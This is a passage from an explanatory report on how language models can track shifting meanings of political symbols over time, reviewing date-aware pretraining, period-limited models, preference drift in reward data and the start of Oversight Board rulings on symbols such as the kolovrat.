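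The researchers then tested a version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, that had seen a line stating the year throughout its post-training. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell it that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. It stated the right year for 332 of the 351 target years (94.6%), but its verb tenses matched the target for only six (1.7%). Its tenses always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. A model that always implied 2023 would have matched one target. A version that had not seen such a line in post-training stated the right year only 50.7% of the time.

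Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, changed the tenses only slightly more. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, each with a different target year, by shifting every year in the post-training data by a fixed amount. All eight gave the target year or one next to it. The year implied by their tenses matched the target exactly only for 2029, came within three years of it for 2017 and 2041, and was still 2020 when the target was 1988.

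Weight editing directly changes selected numbers inside the model. An edit aimed at the tenses brought the year they implied within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year had the opposite result, and no method changed both.

Some models scored well above 1.7%. In a test of nine models from two other families, the largest Qwen 3.5 model stated the right year every time and used tenses that fit that year for 53.3% of targets. None of the others reached 40%, and a Qwen model a third of its size scored 1.1%. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since one of the smallest Qwen models reached 36%. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models.

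How much this matters for symbols depends on the task. A user who asks what the chador meant in 1978 needs the model to recall facts about 1978, not to behave as if it were 1978, and current models answer factual questions about the past well. The Stanford result is more relevant to stories, translations and content labels, where a model has to apply an earlier meaning without being explicitly asked about it. Even there, verb tense may be a poor guide to how models handle symbols, because tense occurs in almost every sentence, while the political meaning of a chador comes up rarely and might be easier to shift.

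### Writing the date into the training text

Dhingra and colleagues introduced the simplest form of time-aware pretraining, which puts a short line with the date before each text so that the model learns to predict the words given the date. The date supplies the period in the mixture formula, so the model no longer has to infer it. In the example of the invented garment, 90% of early passages and 10% of later ones treated it as defiance, and a model trained on undated text gave that reading a probability of 18%. A model trained on dated text could give it 90% after an early date and 10% after a late one.

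Dhingra and colleagues tested the method on facts that hold only for a time. A model trained on dated news memorized these facts better than one trained on the same news without dates. Its confidence about future changes was also more realistic, and it took less computation to update with newly dated text.

A date line could also help a model distinguish when a text was written from the period it describes, which training without dates confuses. The model should continue "The chador is a sign of" as writers in 1978 would have if the line before it is "1978". If the line is "2026", it should continue "In 1978 the chador was a sign of" as people now would, looking back. The two answers might differ considerably, and a user could ask for either. This only works if the dates in the training data record when people wrote the texts.

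Rosin and colleagues extended this idea with *time masking*. They started from BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They added a token for each period to its vocabulary, put the matching token before each text, and trained the model further, sometimes hiding the date token. The model therefore learned to use the date when predicting words and to predict the date from the text. This training took between half an hour and four hours on four graphics cards.

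Hiding the date token during training helped the model estimate how much words had changed in meaning. One test used posts from a Liverpool Football Club forum, whose members had rated how much 97 words changed in meaning between 2011–2013 and 2017. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with these ratings, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. In a shorter training run that never hid the date token, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.26.

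The same method can date sentences, though not very accurately. Given single sentences from the *New York Times*, it chose the right decade out of four 52.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the right year out of 40 9.2% of the time, compared with 2.5%. A single sentence evidently contains limited evidence of its date, which is a good reason to supply the date when it is available.

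For the football forum, Rosin and colleagues estimated a word's change from how easily the model could date sentences containing it. With two periods, the score is the average of |p₁ − p₂| over those sentences, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the two periods. A sentence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.8, and one with 0.5 for each period contributes nothing. A change of topic, like that of "stolen" in the congressional newsletters, could raise this score as easily as a change of meaning.

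### Letting the date change how words affect each other

A date token is one extra item in the text, and a model may give it little weight. In *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, Rosin and Radinsky (2022) instead changed how the model calculates *attention*. Most language models use attention to update their representation of each word with a weighted sum of information from the words around it. The model sets each weight using a score, which is ordinarily the dot product q·k of a query vector q for the word it is updating and a key vector k for the other word. Cosine distance uses the same kind of product.

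Temporal attention adds vectors for the dates, which the model learns in training:

Attention = softmax( Q (TᵀT / ‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d ) V

Q, K and V are tables holding each word's query, key and information. T holds the date vectors, ‖T‖ measures T's size, and d is the length of a query. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Removing the part in brackets leaves ordinary attention.

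When every word in a text has the same date vector t, the score for a pair of words is proportional to (q·t) × (k·t). Suppose q is (3, 1) and k is (2, 1). The ordinary score is 7 for any date. The new score is 3 × 2 = 6 for an early period with the vector (1, 0), and 1 × 1 = 1 for a later period with the vector (0, 1). In principle, "protest" could then strongly affect the representation of "veil" in a text from 1978 and barely affect it in one from 1990.

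Rosin and Radinsky tested the method on words that people had ranked by how much their meaning changed over long periods. The table gives the rank correlation between the models and the human judgments.

| Language | Words tested | Date token with time masking | Temporal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 0.467 | 0.520 |
| Latin | 40 | 0.512 | 0.565 |
| German | 48 | 0.582 | 0.763 |

The gain is clear only in German, since a correlation based on about 40 words is imprecise. Rosin and Radinsky also tuned the training settings separately for each language, which may have helped. A tiny version with 4% of the parameters scored 0.627 in English, higher than the standard model. Combining temporal attention with date tokens improved the English result but worsened the other two. These scores measure how much a word changed, not whether it became an insult or a compliment.

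### One expert for each period

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, kept the periods apart by training a separate model on each one. They divided about 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained an "expert" of 480 million parameters on each slice. When a question arrives with a date, the system switches off every expert whose slice is later and combines the predictions of the rest:

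P(next word) = Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(next word)

The sum covers the remaining experts k, and their weights wₖ add up to 1. In the simplest version, the weights are equal. In others, a small additional network learns to set them from the text. The most elaborate version also trains the experts further so that they work better together.

To test the system, Faro and colleagues built a set of 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that changed between 2013 and 2024. Each question has one correct answer for the stated year and three wrong answers, which are from earlier or later years or are irrelevant. The two versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers also report up to 15% fewer errors in which the system gave an answer from after the stated year. The larger models were trained on different data and received the date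 as words in the prompt, so separating the periods may not explain the whole gain.

The separation also reduced general ability somewhat. Across eight standard tests, the best versions averaged 0.496, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all 100 billion tokens. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion.

TiMoE excludes meanings that arose after a question's date, but it can still mix in outdated ones. Suppose a symbol's meaning reversed at the end of 2018, so that the first three experts give the old meaning a 90% probability and the last three give it 10%. A question dated 2014 uses only the first expert, which correctly gives the old meaning 90%. A question dated 2024 uses all six, and with equal weights the old meaning gets 50%, which matches neither period. Learned weights might favour the later experts, but the network that sets them receives the date only through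 the list of experts that are switched off. Faro and colleagues also tried using only the expert for the question's own period, which would avoid the blend but lose what the other experts learned.

The experts do reflect some changes in association. Faro and colleagues measured how close "coronavirus" was to words such as "lockdown" and "face mask" in each expert. The words were closest in the 2019–2020 expert and farther apart again in the 2022–2023 expert. A similar comparison for "woke" would be easy to run, though it too could miss a change in tone.

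### Models that stop at a chosen date

A model trained only on text from one period has, at least in principle, no later judgments to project backwards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and London court records. Because this is little text for a model of 7.24 billion parameters, the researchers trained on it about two and a half times over.

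Using conversations from modern people or chatbots to turn such a model into an assistant would introduce modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues therefore required every example answer to use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the questions for the smaller of their two sets, which has about 1,000 examples, and people checked them. A version of the period model wrote the questions for the larger set of 287,860. A modern model decided which examples to keep in both sets, so the selection could reflect present-day judgment.

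Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that they wanted to simulate a conversation with someone from the past and to learn about AI from how such a model behaves. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) lists books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law among the model's training sources, and names Anthropic as one of the funders. The training data stops at the end of 1930 for copyright reasons. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that American works from before 1931 are now free to use.

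The third project, *DatedGPT* (2026), is a series of 12 models with much later cutoffs, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The series is mainly meant to prevent lookahead bias, which occurs when a model seems to predict an event that its training text had already described. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens and then from example conversations based on that year's documents. Pretraining took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips per model, or about 24,000 for the series, which a university group could afford.

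| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Size of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | Each year, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion each | About 100 billion tokens each |

A group of economic historians built Ranke-4B. The figures for it come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained similar models on Polish text from before 1918.

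A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still mix views from different times. TypewriterLM's text covers more than two centuries without dates, so the model has the same averaging problem as a modern one, over an earlier period. Luo and colleagues asked it to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a "train" as cars drawn by a locomotive but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. The answers mixed older and newer senses from the period its training text covers, and the question gave no date to indicate which to use. This is the closest any of these projects came to asking a period model about changed meanings, but none of the nine words is political.

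### What the twin comparison shows

Levine and colleagues' model also has a counterpart of the same size trained on modern web text. Comparing the two gives the clearest available evidence of how the training period affects a model, since most other period models also differ from modern ones in size and design. Underwood and colleagues tested both on the Chronologic benchmark, using the version that scores models by their internal probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model assigned the highest probability to the genuine answer.

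| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, text before 1931 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's twin, web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie scored higher than its twin in all three categories, and more than twice as high at filling gaps. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 13% to 25%. The twin's 18.2% is about what guessing would produce.

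Much of the difference in gap-filling scores probably comes from style. Fine-tuning the small modern model Qwen 2.5 on period text raised its gap-filling score from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost as high as Talkie's, but slightly lowered its score on facts and inference. It evidently learned to predict old-fashioned wording without learning much about the period. Talkie's ten-point lead on facts and inference is better evidence that the training period affects what a model treats as true. But the twins also differ in the kinds of text they learned from. A twin trained on modern books and newspapers would separate the effect of the period from that of the genre.

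The advantage disappears when the models have to write their own answers. The chat version of Talkie scored 6.3 out of 100 at filling gaps and 22.6 on facts and inference, while GPT-6 Astra scored above 90 on both. Talkie's answers also read as if they came from 12.6 years after the requested date on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by 4.0 years. Underwood and colleagues suggest that Talkie's answers skew late because its training text contains more from the end of its period, when publishers produced more books.

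Underwood and colleagues conclude that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on the difference between periods, not models kept ignorant of what came later. For research, they think a model trained on a single period could still be the better instrument, because its probabilities might come to reflect how people of the time wrote. They suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability changes with the stated date, nationality or kind of publication. A historian could do the same with "The swastika brings good fortune". However, none of the models Underwood and colleagues tested is accurate enough for this yet.

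### Social attitudes in seven decades of novels

The closest evidence on political valence comes from fiction. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 from each decade. They fine-tuned three modern models (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B) separately on each decade, which gave 21 versions. They had each version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, then used GPT-4 to sort the completions by the gender, sexual orientation, race or religion of the person described.

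Some associations changed in the expected direction. In the Llama versions, the share of completions in which the CEO was a woman rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. Over the same decades, the share in which a woman's partner was another woman, in a sentence about an engagement, rose from 2% to 12%. In a sentence about someone defacing a monument, the share of completions that pointed to a Muslim rose from 22% to 48%. The monument result is the most relevant here because it concerns hostility, which is part of valence.

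Each sentence had 50 completions, however, so many of the changes amount to only a few answers. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the rise in the monument result from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s with the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is a change from 13 completions to 19, which could easily be due to chance. The share had also fallen from 34% in the 1960s to 18% in the 1970s. The paper's significance test compares groups within a decade and does not test changes between decades. The overall rise from 11 completions to 24 is harder to attribute to chance.

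It is also unclear how much of each answer comes from the novels. The term "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s books, according to a word-vector comparison in the same study, so the 1950s version must have inferred its answer from how the novels treat men and women in general or carried it over from its modern pretraining. Madhusudan and colleagues see an advantage in being able to ask about roles that the books seldom mention, but present-day bias can also affect those answers. The 1950s version made a mathematician Black in 28% of completions, compared with 6% for the 2010s version. The 1950s figure seems unlikely to reflect that decade's bestsellers.

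Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels are the main source, because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. For example, all three made the nurse a woman about 70% of the time. The models' modern pretraining could also explain some of that agreement. The evidence that fine-tuning had some effect is stronger. After fine-tuning, 23% of the names and places in Llama's answers about life in the 1950s also appeared in the novels from that decade, compared with 0.4% before.

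Researchers could easily adapt the experiment to symbols by fine-tuning a model on newspapers from each decade and asking it to complete "He saw the Confederate flag on the porch and felt". They would need many more than 50 completions, and a comparison with a model trained only on text from the period to see how much the modern pretraining contributes.

### Scarce text, wrong dates and lost ability

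All these methods need enough text from the right period, and many reversals happened in years that the existing models cover badly. English text is plentiful up to 1930, because its copyright has expired, and web text is plentiful from the 2010s. The swastika's reversal in the West, the chador's years as a sign of protest and the reclaiming of the pink triangle happened largely between those periods. A few series of models cover part of this gap. Ranke-4B goes up to 1946, and Luo and colleagues mention a family of small models trained on American newspapers, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. But English text would mostly show how foreign correspondents interpreted the chador.

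Dates are often missing or wrong, especially on the web. Faro and colleagues had to use the date on which a program collected each page, which keeps later writing out of each time slice but lets in much older writing. Even for printed books, *Wieszcz-XIX* treats the date in a library catalogue as a claim that researchers have to check.

Misleading catalogue dates let later text into TypewriterLM's training data. The catalogue date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. When asked when Czechoslovakia became a republic, the model answered 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which dates from 1789.

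Such leaks seem rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after 1913, the model gave fully correct answers at most 0.1% of the time. But it did so at most 6.2% of the time for events before 1913, so a model with better recall might have revealed more leaks. They acknowledge that later social values could also have leaked in, but they did not test for this. That kind of leak would be more serious for a political symbol. One modern preface describing an emblem as hateful could affect the model's answers even if it mentioned no later events.

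Period models are also weaker in general. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which guessing gives 25%, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 65.9%. Part of the gap comes from the language of the test. When Luo and colleagues had a subset of the questions rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54.0%, which was still higher. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which presents assistants with cutoffs as early as 1999, also acknowledges that limiting the dates of the training data necessarily reduces performance.

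A model trained on text from a single period cannot describe a reversal. A model whose text ends in 1913 might explain the swastika as a lucky sign, which would be a useful record of the older meaning, but it could not warn a user that the sign later became the emblem of the Nazi party. Describing the change requires text from both sides of it, either in one model that uses dates or in several period models whose answers someone compares. Successive cutoff dates make this comparison harder because each later model is normally trained on the earlier text too, so a model with a 1946 cutoff would still have learned from texts of the 1900s that treat the swastika as lucky.

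No published experiment appears to have tested any of these training methods on political valence. Dhingra et al. and Faro et al. tested models on facts, and the work on time masking and temporal attention measured how much the meanings of words had changed. *ChronoCulture*, which tests models on past survey answers, lists training on dated sources as future work. The work with novels comes closest, but it concerns groups of people, not symbols, and it used ordinary fine-tuning of modern models.

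In a small first experiment, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same newspapers, one with the dates attached and one without, and ask both about symbols that reversed during the period and symbols that did not. If dates help with valence, the copy trained with dates should do better mainly on the reversed symbols. The newspapers would have to come from more than one political camp, so that the researchers don't mistake a disagreement between camps for a reversal.

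## Preference data that goes out of date

Dates in the pretraining text could help a model distinguish a symbol's older and newer meanings, but post-training then affects which meaning it gives. Part of post-training relies on preference data, and raters' preferences can change over time, which researchers call *preference drift*. A model trained on old preference data may give answers that current raters would reject.

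### From comparisons to a score

A rater's choice shows only that one answer beat another. To learn from many such choices, developers usually give each answer a score, called its *reward*, using the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that the Chronologic benchmark uses to rank answers. For answers A and B with rewards r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is 1.39 higher, A has an 80% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Usually a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict rewards from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has rated. Developers then adjust the language model to write answers with high rewards while keeping it fairly close to its starting point.

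The formula has no term for the date, so it gives a choice the same probability whether someone made it in 2019 or 2026. A change of mind therefore looks like random disagreement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the feedback does not update after developers collect it, even while people are using the model.

Giving each answer a single score simplifies people's preferences, even at a single date. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. A poor fit to the formula therefore does not by itself show that preferences have changed.

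### What pooling does to a reversal

In an invented example, developers have 10,000 comparisons of two answers about a symbol whose meaning has reversed. Of these, 7,000 come from before the reversal, and 80% favour answer A. The other 3,000 come from afterwards, and 80% favour answer B. Across the whole dataset, A wins 5,600 + 600 = 6,200 comparisons, or 62%, although current raters prefer B by four to one.

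If each older comparison counts one fifth as much as a newer one, A has 1,120 + 600 = 1,720 out of a weighted total of 4,400, or 39%. The table shows how the result depends on the weight.

| Weight of each older comparison | A's share | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 3/7 | 50% | 0 |
| 1/5 | 39% | −0.44 |
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 |

Only giving the older ratings a weight of zero fully recovers the current view, and that discards 70% of the data. Applying the same rule to ratings of how to sort a list would throw away useful data, because nobody has changed their mind about that. Without dates, developers also couldn't tell whether raters had changed their views or had always split 62 to 38. Undated text creates the same identification problem.

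A model may then exaggerate the pooled majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions the training data covered, the models favoured the majority group by more than its share of the data. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect. In the invented example, where the outdated answer has a 62% majority, the model could therefore give that answer more than 62% of the time.

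Adding recent comparisons may not be enough to correct a model trained on outdated preferences. Liu and colleagues further trained models that already leaned towards one party. When they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model from comparisons without a separate reward model, a balanced set of comparisons left the models close to where they had started. Strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. Fine-tuning on roughly balanced example answers worked much better.

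Example answers may matter more than ratings. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on example conversations set most of the stances, often very early. The preference stage usually changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard data tended to take the same side. On climate change, for example, it had a larger effect, with one preference method raising the probability of a supportive answer by 27 percentage points and another by 20. Developers who worry about outdated ratings should probably also check the age of their example conversations.

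### Giving older comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, present an early method for preference drift, which they first released in 2024 and call non-stationary direct preference optimization. They let the reward depend on the date as well as on the question and the answer, and they aim for the reward at the present time, T. During training, a comparison from time t has the weight:

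γ^(T − t − 1)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Two of the three main experiments use 0.95, at which a comparison loses half its weight in 13 or 14 time steps. A comparison 50 steps older than the newest counts for about 8% as much. Setting γ to 1 would restore ordinary DPO.

The experiments used Llama 2 and three kinds of test data, each spread over 100 time steps:

- *Survey questions about global issues.* The preferences began as those of people in the United States and gradually became those of people in Brazil, Japan or Germany.
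- *General requests to a chatbot.* One reward model chose the better answer up to a certain step, and a different reward model chose it afterwards.
- *Requests that test harmlessness.* A score for helpfulness chose the better answer at first, and a score for safety later replaced it, either suddenly or gradually.

Son and colleagues measured how often the trained model ranked two unseen answers in the order that matched the final preferences. On the survey questions, their method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. On the other two kinds of data, it beat ordinary DPO by up to about 20 points when nearly all the preferences had changed shortly before the end. It matched ordinary DPO when no preferences had changed.

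No real raters changed their preferences over time in these tests. In the survey test, the researchers treated a difference between countries as a change over time, and programs made every choice in the other two. Discounting the American answers was correct only because the researchers had labelled them as the past. If the same answers had come from two countries in one year, it would have been a mistake to discount either country's answers.

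For the harmlessness data, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would seldom know. The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in a simpler simulation stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97. A more serious limit is that discounting helped little when no more than 70% of the pairs had changed. A few reversed symbols would affect only a tiny part of a general dataset, so an overall score would probably not show whether the method had helped with them.

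The researchers also tried adding the time step to each question and training with ordinary DPO, which made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence against fixing preference data by adding dates, because the steps were just numbers up to 100 and the test used a step that had not appeared in training. Real years, which a model already associates with events, might work better.

Later methods are designed to forget less. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) points out that a person who starts to prefer longer answers still wants accurate ones. Its system chooses among answers from 21 language models for each of 1,500 users. When a user's rating is surprisingly far from the system's prediction, the system becomes less confident only about the answer features involved in the error. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount everything equally. For a symbol,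 this would mean relearning what raters think of that symbol while keeping what the system has learned about their views on clear prose. But this study too simulated the drift, by flipping some users' preferences.

Two other proposals avoid a single pooled score. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) periodically asks new participants a small selection of the original questions, then builds reward models from their answers and adds these models to a jury. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a model examples of people's choices from which to infer what they want, so developers need not retrain it whenever preferences change. Either approach could in principle keep earlier and later raters separate.

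### How much drift researchers have measured

Ratings can change without any change in values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in every session. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. If a similar study of symbols found that 15% of answers had changed after five years, that would be evidence of a reversal only if most of the changes went in the same direction.

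*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the largest study of drift in chatbot ratings, found that voters became harder to satisfy. It analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that stayed the same throughout. Voters did not know which models they were judging. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the language, difficulty and type of question barely reduced the trend.

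Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the first months, when there were few votes. Bradley-Terry rewards depend mainly on which answer wins, so a general rise in standards should affect them little. It would matter more for labels such as "acceptable", because an answer that passed in 2023 might fail a year later. However, the votes cover every kind of question and the data doesn't include the questions, so these totals would not show a reversal in how people judged answers about a few political symbols.

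Chen and colleagues also show how to correct for a shared change in standards. For each model, they used votes on pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted that change. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Researchers studying symbols could do something similar by having raters regularly re-rate a fixed set of answers, including some about symbols whose meaning has not changed.

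Ratings of similar material several years apart exist, but they come from different people. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification*, compared judgments of online comments made by raters in 2017, 2022 and 2023. On their measure, 1 means that two groups agree about as well as the members within each group do. Two groups of experts from 2023 scored 0.73 and 0.85 with the 2017 raters, but only 0.19 and 0.42 with a general group from 2022. The experts therefore agreed more with raters from six years earlier than with raters from one year earlier. The researchers conclude that raters' backgrounds mattered more than the date, though the comparison with the experts relies on ten people and 50 comments.

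Adding just one rater can make it look as if opinions have changed over time. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), an annotator who joined in the third round marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the new annotator raises the average from 27% to 40%, even if no one changed their mind.

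Working conditions matter as well. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Two of them showed signs of labelling mechanically.

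Researchers have to use text instead of ratings to study changes in values over longer periods. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on each of nine centuries. The resulting 18 models answer questions and express preferences in place of people from each century. An AI system then has to follow the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with these models without holding back their development.

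Qiu and colleagues compared methods that repeatedly retrain on the latest century's preferences with methods that extrapolate the trend. Neither was consistently better, and they call the results exploratory. They acknowledge that the models standing in for each century reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One reason may be that each began as a modern model already trained on later text. Century-long steps are also far too long for most political symbols. In Iran, covering the head went from a sign of protest to a legal requirement in under ten years, so both meanings would fall within one century's model.

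The documented drift is therefore mainly inconsistency over two weeks and rising standards over 16 months. No published study appears to have asked comparable groups of raters to judge the same answers about a political symbol before and after its meaning changed. Given the history of "woke", such ratings would probably change, but nobody knows by how much, or how many outdated comparisons are in the data developers use.

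### Following fashion, and the dated answer

The main objection to discounting older ratings is that newer ones aren't necessarily better, so a model might just follow fashion. With γ at 0.95 and equal numbers of ratings in each of 100 steps, the latest 14 steps carry just over half the total weight. If a step is a week, ratings from three months of anger after a news event could outweigh those from the previous year and a half. Qiu and colleagues raise the related concern that AI systems which only follow current values tend to reinforce them, including any that people will later regard as mistakes.

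Keswani and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why people changed their answers. Giving recent choices more weight could suit changes that came from reflection, while noise-tolerant methods could suit changes that came from tiredness. The choices alone often don't reveal the reason. When a symbol's meaning has reversed, both earlier and later raters may have been right. Someone who preferred "defiance" as the meaning of the chador in 1978 and someone who preferred "loyalty" in 1988 could each have been describing their own time accurately, in which case discounting the first rating discards correct information about 1978.

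One reply is that the conflict comes from offering raters only A and B. A third answer, C, could be a *dated answer*, which says what the symbol meant, to whom and when. Raters in 1978 could not have judged a statement about 1988, but each group could accept the part about its own time. Suppose that in both periods C beats the more popular of A and B 70% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would beat the less popular one about 90% of the time. C would then win at least 70% of its comparisons with either answer, however heavily developers discounted the older ratings.

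This reply fails if raters reward agreement with their own side. Suppose instead that supporters of A and supporters of B each choose C over their own answer only 30% of the time, but choose it over the rival answer 90% of the time. If a share s of the ratings comes from supporters of the answer that C is up against, C's share of the wins is:

0.3s + 0.9(1 − s)

C wins more than half of its comparisons with an answer only when s, the share of raters who support that answer, is below two thirds. In the pooling example, if everyone who chose B is treated as a supporter of B, those supporters make up 80% of current raters. C would then lose to B, with 42% of the wins, if only current ratings counted. If all 10,000 ratings counted equally, A would have 62% of the supporters and B 38%, and C would beat both. Heavy discounting of older ratings can therefore make C, the dated answer, lose because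 it leaves one camp with too large a majority.

It is unclear how often real raters behave this way, because no published study appears to have measured whether they reward their own side in answers about political symbols. The nearest evidence is on hate speech. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) tested 170 annotators and found that the labels they chose were related to individual differences, including age and personality. If raters are partisan, their bias could also affect a model's answers to questions they didn't rate. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on one group's answers also moved the models towards that group on survey questions outside the training data, though by less.

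Recruiting raters from both camps would address this problem more directly than discounting by date. Developers could also use their written rules for political questions to tell raters to reward an answer that includes dates, even when the raters prefer their own side's answer. But raters can reward such an answer only if they see one. If both answers in every pair give the same undated meaning, a model can't learn from the ratings to include dates. Bhatia and colleagues found that answers in standard data were similar, which suggests that such pairs may be common.

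## Platform rulings on symbols with competing meanings

Case reports from social media platforms give reasons for each decision, while preference data shows only which answer a rater chose. There are far fewer case reports, but each one describes a real use of a symbol and explains how its meaning there was decided, including any dissent. The rules interpreted in these cases also govern a vast number of posts that no specialist ever sees.

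Some of the most detailed reports come from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer difficult cases to it. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations.

Language models are taking over much of routine enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta was testing tools built on these models and would soon rely less on outside moderators. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. The Board's reasoning about symbols is therefore increasingly relevant to how language models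 should interpret them.

### Three posts with old European symbols

The Oversight Board's decision *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (12 June 2025) covers three Instagram posts that Meta referred to the Board. The policy at issue, Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, bans content that glorifies, supports or represents hateful ideologies, including Nazism and white nationalism. It also bans "unclear references" to them, such as a picture with no caption. The policy allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but Meta removes a post by default if the user's intention is unclear.

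The kolovrat is a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. In April 2016 a user posted a picture of a woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face, and superimposed a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army" on the scarf. The caption expressed pride in being Slavic and called the kolovrat a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love. The user also wanted their people to "wake up" and vowed to pursue their dreams "to the death".

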